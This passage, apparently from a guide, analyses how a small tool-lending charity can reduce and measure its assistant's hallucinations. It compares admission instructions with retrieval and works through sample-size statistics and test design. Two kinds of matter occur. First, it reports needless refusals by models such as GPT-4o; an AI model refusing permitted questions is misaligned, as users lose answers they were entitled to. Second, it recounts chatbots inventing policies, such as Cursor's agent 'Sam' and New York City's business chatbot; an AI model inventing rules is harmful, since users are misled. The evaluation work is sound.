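For example, with retrieval alone, the share of wrong answers is 0.08 × 0.6 + 0.92 × 0.02 = 0.048 + 0.018, or 6.6%. Each method alone removes more than half of the wrong answers, and together they remove about four-fifths, but only retrieval adds right answers.

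The close result between the two single methods is an accident of the chosen figures. With e unchanged, retrieval alone gives fewer wrong answers than the instruction alone if

(gap left by retrieval) / (original gap) < (g with instruction − e) / (g with retrieval − e)

Here the right-hand side is 0.18/0.58, or 0.31, so the search must find at least 69% of the missing answers. The example assumes it finds 73%. Other changes can also reverse the order.

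| Change to the example | Instruction only | Retrieval only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 6.6% | 3.4% |
| The search finds only half of the missing answers (u = 0.15) | 7.4% | 10.7% | 4.7% |
| The model barely responds to the instruction (g = 0.45) | 14.9% | 6.6% | 5.4% |
| The model responds very well to it (g = 0.05) | 2.9% | 6.6% | 2.2% |
| Many documents are out of date (e = 0.08 with retrieval) | 7.4% | 12.2% | 9.0% |
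| Common knowledge (u = 0.03, or 0.008 with retrieval), with slightly unreliable documents (e = 0.03) | 2.5% | 3.5% | 3.1% |

In the last two rows, using both methods is worse than using the instruction alone. When the original gap is 30%, this happens once retrieval raises e above about 6%. When the gap is only 3%, retrieval has so little to fix that one extra error per hundred available answers outweighs the benefit. The figure in the last row would be 3.4% with neither method, so retrieval alone would be slightly worse than using neither.

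The example also assumes that the instruction causes no needless refusals. Suppose it made the system decline a tenth of the questions it could answer, as GPT-4o did in Hintsanen's small test. Without retrieval, the system would give about 7 fewer right answers and about 9 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions, so the instruction would be worthwhile if a wrong answer did at least three-quarters as much harm as a right one did good. With retrieval, it would give 9 fewer right answers and only 3 or 4 fewer wrong ones, so a wrong answer would have to do about 2.7 times as much harm as a right one did good. Developers therefore have to be more careful to avoid wording that causes needless refusals as the search improves.

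### What the share of wrong answers leaves out

Two systems with the same share of wrong answers can differ greatly in how many questions they leave unanswered. GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined roughly half of the questions in *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about people, places and other subjects. The paper recommends that a model that declines at least tell the user where to find the answer. During the charity's opening hours, "I don't know the late fee, but the desk can tell you" is nearly as useful as an answer.

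An instruction adds a sentence to the prompt and takes almost no extra compute. Retrieval adds a search and more text for the model to process. Do Rosario and colleagues measured both.

| System | Median time | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, no documents | 3.0 seconds | $0.60 |
| GPT-5.4 with OpenAI's file search | 9.2 seconds | $47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash with Google's file search | 12.4 seconds | $1.80 |
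| CustomGPT.ai with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.0 seconds | $100 |

At a few hundred questions a month, a small charity could afford any of these, and the delay might bother members more than the cost. In Huang and colleagues' tests, searching only when the model had low confidence cut the median time from 1.9 to 1.3 seconds on CRAG, but only from 1.9 to 1.8 seconds on SimpleQA, where ConfQA had low confidence on nearly every question. Selective searching would also save little time on questions about the charity's rules, which no model has learned.

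For retrieval, upkeep is a larger burden than running costs. Whenever a deposit changes, someone at the charity has to replace the price list and delete the old copy, or the system will give false answers with a citation attached. An instruction to admit ignorance doesn't need these updates, but someone has to test its effect again when the model changes.

But retrieval lets a member check the answer. If a model answers "£20" without retrieving documents, the member can't tell from the answer whether the figure came from training data or was made up. With a link to the price list, the member can check the figure in seconds, provided the page contains it.

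### Whether either method is enough alone

Relying on an instruction makes most sense when the model is capable and the questions concern common knowledge. Little of the needed knowledge is then missing from the model, so retrieval has little to add and may introduce errors. Huang and colleagues' CRAG results are consistent with this, since the instruction prevented wrong answers at least as well as retrieval did. But the model was still wrong on a fifth of the questions, so the results are better evidence for choosing the instruction over that particular search system than for the instruction being sufficient. Newer models have more knowledge, and some produce far fewer guesses, so the argument is more plausible for a question about drill bits than it was in 2024. A deployer also has to be confident that users will ask only common-knowledge questions.

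Answering questions about private and recent facts requires retrieval or some other source of information, because an instruction gives the model no new facts. Documents can also help considerably with public facts that the model might have learned. GPT-5.4's share of right answers rose from 29% to 95% with documents that contained nearly every answer.

Others hold that retrieval is unsafe unless the system can also abstain. Hintsanen's results support this directly, but they come from only 50 questions, most of them designed to require a refusal. Although do Rosario and colleagues tested only public facts, they expect that a system that never declines a question will invent answers when it is given private documents. The Minecraft results make that expectation reasonable. When the facts were missing from the documents, and apparently from the models' memory too, about 30% of the responses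 after one search gave an answer despite an instruction to decline.

How unsafe this is depends on how many questions the documents leave unanswered. If the charity's handbook answered 99 questions in 100, a model that guessed at the rest would add at most one wrong answer per hundred. Few organisations know in advance what share of questions their documents will answer, and adding an instruction takes little effort. The charity could tell the assistant to answer questions about prices, fees and rules only from the documents, and to use its general knowledge for advice on tools. That would avoid most of the needless refusals that a strict documents-only rule causes, while keeping the model from guessing at facts it could not have learned. The charity would still need to test the wording before relying on it, because Google's system answered 53 of 54 unsupported questions despite its instruction.

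## What it shows when a small deployment has no observed hallucinations

Suppose the charity gives its assistant the handbook and an instruction to admit when it doesn't know. Over a month, the assistant answers 200 questions and nobody reports a made-up answer. Someone at the charity might conclude that the assistant is reliable, since they told it to admit ignorance and haven't seen it make anything up.

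The instruction alone is weak support for this, because its effect varies so much between systems. The argument therefore depends on the 200 answers, and it works only if that is enough answers to reveal a problem, people notice and report made-up information, later questions resemble the first 200, and the assistant would give the same answers if asked the same questions again.

### How much 200 clean answers can rule out

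In the most favourable case, a perfect checker reads every answer. If each answer independently has the same chance p of containing a hallucination, where p is the true rate, the chance that none of n answers contains one is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| True rate | Inventions expected in 200 answers | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 0.5% | 1 | 37% |
| 1% | 2 | 13% |
| 1.5% | 3 | 5% |
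| 3% | 6 | 0.2% |

A clean month makes a rate of 3% very unlikely, but it would happen 13% of the time at a rate of 1%. Statisticians usually draw the line at the rate that would produce a clean result only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = −3.00. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If none of n answers contains a hallucination, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the hallucination rate at about 3/n. For 200 answers, the limit is 1.5%, or about 150 hallucinations in 10,000 questions. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), for small medical trials in which no participant has the side effect under study. The exact limit is 1.49% for 200 answers, so the approximation makes little difference. For 20 answers, the rule gives 15% and the exact formula gives 13.9%.

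The 1.5% is an upper limit. The true rate may well be much lower, but 200 answers are too few to show that. The best guess is still above zero under any reasonable assumption about which rates were likely beforehand. For example, if the charity had considered every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely, which is artificial, the chance of an invention in the next answer would be 1/(200 + 2), or about 0.5%.

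Solving the same equation for n gives the number of clean answers that a claim requires.

| Claim about the true rate | Clean answers needed |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 |
| Below 1% | 299 |
| Below 0.5% | 598 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 |

At 200 questions a month, the charity would need about 15 months to support the last claim, with no change to the assistant in that time.

These numbers are also valid only if the answers are independent, but members tend to ask the same things. Suppose the 200 questions were 50 questions, each asked four times. A common correction divides the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of times each question was asked and ρ is the correlation between the repeats. If the assistant always repeats its answer, ρ is 1, the 200 answers count as 50, and the limit rises to 5.8%. If ρ is 0.5, they count as 80, and the limit is 3.7%.

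Counting individual claims instead of answers doesn't make up for a small sample. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) tested three tools on questions about a collection of documents and found that most responses contained no hallucinations, but faulty responses often contained several. Gemini averaged four per faulty response, NotebookLM three and ChatGPT 1.5. So 200 answers with five claims each are much weaker evidence than 1,000 independent claims.

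### Inventions that nobody notices

The charity relies on its members to catch inventions, and they may not notice one or may not report it. If d is the share of inventions that someone both notices and reports, the 200 answers put an upper limit of 1.49% on p × d, so the upper limit on the true rate p is 1.49%/d. If one invention in five is reported, that limit is about 7.4%, or about 740 inventions in 10,000 questions.

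A clean month is also much weaker evidence when few inventions are detected. Suppose the charity initially thought it equally likely that its assistant invents 0.1% of its answers or 1%. With a perfect checker, a clean month has an 82% chance at the lower rate and a 13% chance at the higher one, so seeing one raises the probability of the lower rate from 50% to 86%. If people report only one invention in five, those chances become 96% and 67%, and a clean month raises the probability of the lower rate only to 59%.

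One in five is a reasonable estimate for errors that sound plausible. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which 308 American adults each answered eight two-choice factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, they saw a response from a fictional AI assistant that was wrong half the time. The researchers asked them not to search the web, but half of the responses included links to sources.

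| What the participant had | Rejected Theta's wrong answers | Rejected Theta's right answers |
|---|---|---|
| No sources | 19.5% | 27.3% |
| Sources, not opened | 24.2% | 25.2% |
| Sources, at least one opened | 37.0% | 18.3% |

Without sources, participants rejected right answers more often than wrong ones, so most of the 19.5% probably didn't come from spotting errors. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the false answers seemed more plausible than the true ones. Their figures may therefore be too pessimistic for ordinary questions, although a member who has to ask about the late fee also doesn't know the answer.

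Opening a source helped, but participants who did so still accepted 63% of the wrong answers. Of the 308 participants who could open source links, 189 never did. Participants also accepted wrong answers more often when Theta explained them, unless the explanation contradicted itself. They rejected 30% of the wrong answers with inconsistent explanations and 17% of those with consistent ones.

Professionals miss errors too. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to fictitious patients and missed, on average, two-thirds of the faulty ones. They sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to epocrates, and 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

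Whether people notice an error depends on what kind it is and whether they know to look for it. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, had ten scientists question a retrieval system about papers they had written. The system used an older open model, Mixtral 8x7B. All ten noticed that it had misinterpreted their work, but only one noticed invented details in a citation, and that was because the scientist's own name was wrong. When the researchers supplied a checklist that covered citations, at least five scientists found such errors.

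A specific detail can make an invented claim more convincing. In April 2026, Claude told the researcher Sam Illingworth that a paper had proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) reports catching the error only because of having co-authored the paper, which didn't study memory. Illingworth finds newer models much better but adds that people stop checking as mistakes become rarer, so the detection rate d may fall along with the hallucination rate p.

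YouGov's *One in nine Britons who use AI for factfinding* found that 17% of people who use AI for facts, and 11% of those who do so every day, had never noticed it being wrong or making things up. These people are much more likely to have missed errors than to have received none. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 18% of participants said they had never experienced a hallucination, and another 14% were unsure. One of them wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected". More than half of those who had noticed hallucinations recognised them mainly by the poor quality of the content, a method that would miss a well-written invention.

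d also depends on whether people report the errors they notice. Someone let down by an answer may phone the desk next time instead of reporting it. Drug safety has a similar problem, because doctors and patients report only some side effects. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulatory guidance advises against using such voluntary reports to estimate how common a side effect is. By contrast, the rule of three applies to the people a trial studied. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking of any claim that no harm occurred how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, and how many patients they followed for how long. A charity that waits for complaints has not looked thoroughly for hallucinations.

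For this charity, d would vary greatly with the subject. A member who has been wrongly told that the ladder deposit is £15 will discover the mistake at the desk. But if the assistant invents a rule that borrowers of power saws must first take a safety course, some members will give up on borrowing a saw, and the charity will almost never learn why.

### Questions the pilot didn't contain

A clean month's result also applies only to that month's mix of questions. In the formula u·g + (1 − u)·e, an admission instruction mainly affects the guess rate, g, which only questions in the gap can test. If 2% of the 200 questions fall in the gap, that is four questions. An assistant that guesses wrongly on half of such questions has a 0.5⁴, or about 6%, chance of abstaining on all four. With four clean answers, the exact formula gives an upper limit on g of 53%, so even with perfect checking, the pilot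 shows very little about whether the instruction works.

The other 196 questions mostly test whether the assistant can read the handbook. That is useful to know, but it answers a different question.

The gap share can rise quickly after a pilot. The first users are often staff and volunteers, who ask about things they know the handbook covers and use its wording. New members might ask about things it doesn't cover, such as whether the charity delivers, whether its insurance covers a borrower's neighbour, or whether a 16-year-old can borrow a drill. If u rises from 2% to 20% while the assistant stays the same and g remains 0.5, invented answers to gap questions rise from 1% to 10% of all answers.

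Hallucination rates also vary by topic. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) found hallucinations in 31.4% of 800 exchanges between real users and 25 older models, with higher rates in some subjects, such as mathematics. If the charity starts lending electric bicycles, members will ask about batteries and road rules, and a month of questions about ladders is a poor guide to how the assistant will handle those.

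Changing the model, prompt, search settings or handbook can also change how often the assistant invents answers. Results from before such a change come from a different system, so the charity can't simply add them to later ones to reach 299 or 2,995. If the supplier allows it, the charity should keep the model version fixed so that it knows when the model changes.

### Answers that vary with the day and the wording

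An assistant may even answer the same question differently the next time it is asked. In October 2026, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact published *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first results of a benchmark designed partly to measure this. Its staff asked leading AI models the same questions every day for ten weeks. They manually annotated several chatbots' repeated responses to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support.

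Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the core misinformation behind some of the more sensitive questions. But some chatbots presented outdated information as current or gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. In a handful of cases a model was clearly inconsistent over time, and one failed to give a coherent answer. The results can't establish a general error rate because there were only 22 questions. They show why testing a question once isn't enough, since an error that appears on some days can easily be absent on the day of the test.

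The Open Data Institute found extremely high variance in models' answers to questions about British public services, with a "long tail". If an assistant's worst answers are concentrated in a few questions, a small pilot will probably miss them. Users might not catch them either. *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, Computer Weekly's article on the institute's research, reports that people tend to follow wrong automated advice because they overlook signs of error or trust the system's judgement above their own.

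Wording can matter as much as timing. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) call it prompt multiplicity when different versions of a prompt give similar overall accuracy but different answers to individual questions. They tested 16 models on eight sets of questions, changing the wording, the order of worked examples or the order of multiple-choice options. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, Llama 2 13B Chat scored about 35% whatever the order of the options, with a standard deviation of less than half a percentage point, but its answer changed with the order on 60.5% of the questions. Llama 3 8B Instruct had almost the same accuracy, but its answer changed on only 31%.

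A model's overall score can therefore stay stable while its individual answers change between versions of the prompt. Ganesh and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmark scores overstate what a model can reliably get right, because some answers counted as right are right only for one version of the prompt. The models they tested are old and the questions were multiple choice, so the percentages don't carry over to a current help assistant.

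Their finding on retrieval is more relevant to the charity. Adding a keyword search of Wikipedia reduced errors overall, but a model's answers began to vary with the wording on many questions it had always got wrong in the same way. Ganesh and colleagues traced much of this to the search, which found different documents for different versions of the same question. The charity's assistant could give the correct figure when asked about "the deposit on a ladder" but invent one when asked what to pay up front for "some steps".

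Suppose members use ten equally common wordings for a question, and one of them makes the search fail and the assistant invent an answer. A pilot that tests the question once, with a wording chosen at random, has a 90% chance of missing the problem. Five such tests would miss it 59% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding it would require 29.

### Assistants that invented a policy

Three well-known cases show what such errors look like once an assistant is in use, and how they came to light.

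In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for incorrect advice from its website chatbot and awarded Jake Moffatt about C$650 in damages. Moffatt was booking flights after a grandmother's death, and the chatbot said that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's policy didn't allow claims after travel, and the chatbot's reply linked to the page that explained this. The airline gave no information about how the chatbot worked, so the decision doesn't establish that it used a language model.

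The second case did involve a generative system. Ars Technica reported in April 2025 that users of Cursor, an AI code editor, were being logged out when they switched between computers. When one user emailed the company for help, an AI agent called Sam replied that a new policy limited each subscription to one device, but no such policy existed. Several users said they were cancelling before the company corrected the reply and apologised.

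New York City's chatbot for business owners had been public for about five months when The Markup reported in March 2024 that it was telling employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips and telling landlords they could refuse tenants who pay with housing vouchers. Both practices are illegal in the city.

None of these cases provides an error rate, because nobody knows how many questions the three systems answered correctly. They are also a biased sample, since only made-up answers that somebody exposed can become well known. Moffatt had money at stake and kept a screenshot, Cursor's customers could compare the answers they received online, and journalists tested the New York chatbot. A small charity's assistant could make the same kind of mistake without anyone exposing it.

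### A test that would support a claim of reliability

The charity could run a better test by looking for invented claims where they are most likely and measuring how many of them the checkers miss.

1. **Fix the system and the rules.** Record the model version, prompt and documents, and define what counts as an invention. Choose the number of questions in advance. If the charity corrects an error and then repeats the same questions, it will eventually get a clean result whatever the true rate is.
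2. **Ask questions that have no answer.** These could be about tools that don't exist or rules the charity has never made. They are easy to write, but an unfamiliar product name may itself prompt the model to abstain, so most should mention ordinary tools.
3. **Remove documents.** Take real questions, delete every passage that contains the answer, and ask them again. The search will still return related passages, as it would for a genuine gap. This works best for the charity's own rules, which the model can't have learned elsewhere.
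4. **Ask answerable questions too.** Include a random sample from the assistant's logs, and count needless refusals as well as inventions. Otherwise an assistant that declined every question would pass.
5. **Repeat and reword.** Use members' own wordings where possible, and spread the repeats over several days.
6. **Check blind.** Have people compare each answer with the handbook without knowing which questions were planted or which version of the assistant gave the answer. Give them a checklist that includes citations, and add some answers with known errors.

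The known errors in the last step show how good the checkers are. Software can help with the checking, but its accuracy on published tests may be misleading. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether similarity in meaning to the question could identify the right answer in a pair of right and invented answers, where guessing would succeed 50% of the time. It did so in 88–97% of pairs from a standard set with false answers written by a language model, but in only 69–78% of pairs from a set with false answers written by people. A method that checked whether one text logically followed from another scored only 57.5% on the second set. Language models used as graders also disagree widely, as they did about repaired answers in the tests by Mulakkayala and colleagues.

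#### Correcting for checkers' mistakes

Suppose the checkers flag a share s of real inventions and, by mistake, a share f of clean answers. The share of answers they flag is then

q = s·p + f(1 − p)

and solving for the true rate gives

p = (q − f)/(s − f)

If checkers catch 80% of the planted errors and wrongly flag 2% of clean answers, a flagged share of 3% means a true rate of about 0.01/0.78, or 1.3%. Rechecking every flagged answer can remove most of the false alarms, but it can't recover the inventions the checkers missed. If they flag nothing, the upper limit on the true rate must be divided by the share of errors they catch. To show a rate below 1% with checkers who catch 80% of errors, the charity would need 373 unflagged answers instead of 299. If it relied on users who catch one invention in five, it would need 1,497.

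The estimate of s is also uncertain. If checkers catch 18 of 20 planted errors, the estimate is 90%, but the true share could be as low as 72% by the same 95% standard.

#### Combining the parts

Testing the two sources of error separately makes the result less dependent on the mix of questions. Suppose the assistant abstains on all 150 unanswerable questions and gives no wrong answers to 300 answerable ones, and the checkers make no mistakes. The limits are 2.0% for g and 1.0% for e. The charity can estimate u from its logs and put these limits into the formula.

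| Gap share among users' questions | Limit after the separate tests | Limit after 200 pilot questions, four of them in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 6.6% |
| 30% | 1.3% | 17% |

The separate tests give nearly the same limit whether 2% or 30% of users' questions fall in the gap. The pilot's limit rises steeply with that share because four questions provide little information about g. Both columns use 95% limits for g and e, so the chance that at least one is too low can be up to 10%, and a cautious tester would use somewhat more questions. If checkers catch 80% of inventions, the 1.1% becomes 1.4%.

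The test is still useful if it finds one invented answer. The upper limit is then about 4.7/n for n answers, so one invention among the 300 answerable questions would raise the limit on e from 1.0% to 1.6%. The charity can correct the cause, but it then needs new questions to show that the correction worked.

After launch, the charity should keep checking a random sample of real answers, because the questions and documents will continue to change. A monthly sample of 50 would have a 92% chance of including at least one invention if the rate of inventions had risen to 5%, but only a 39% chance if it had risen to 1%. A small increase could therefore go unnoticed for months. Complaints can't replace the random sample, because people report only the errors they notice.

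### Whether low-stakes uses need less

A small charity could reasonably object that this much checking is out of proportion to the risk. Illingworth estimates that opening a source and checking a figure takes about two minutes, so checking 450 answers would take about 15 hours. If the true hallucination rate were 1.5%, 200 questions a month would produce about three invented answers. If the worst result is a wasted trip, the charity might accept those errors and spend the time on other work, such as repairing ladders.

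The objection is right about the size of the test. A tool library has no reason to show a hallucination rate below 0.1%, and an upper limit of 5% may be good enough for opening times. But the charity has to know roughly what rate it is accepting. If one invented answer in five is reported, a month with no reports is compatible with about 15 invented answers as well as with none.

The stakes also vary from question to question, even with the same assistant. The same help page that gives opening times may receive a question about the maximum load of a ladder. The charity could send such questions to staff, or have the software show the manufacturer's leaflet instead of a generated answer. A looser standard would then be easier to defend for the remaining questions.

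A useful test can be much smaller than the full one. Checking an assistant's answers to 20 realistic questions that the handbook can't answer takes less than an hour. An assistant that guesses wrongly on half of such questions would pass all 20 about once in a million attempts, and one that guesses wrongly on a fifth would pass about 1% of the time. Those 20 questions are a much better test of whether the instruction works than a month of ordinary use that includes only four such questions.
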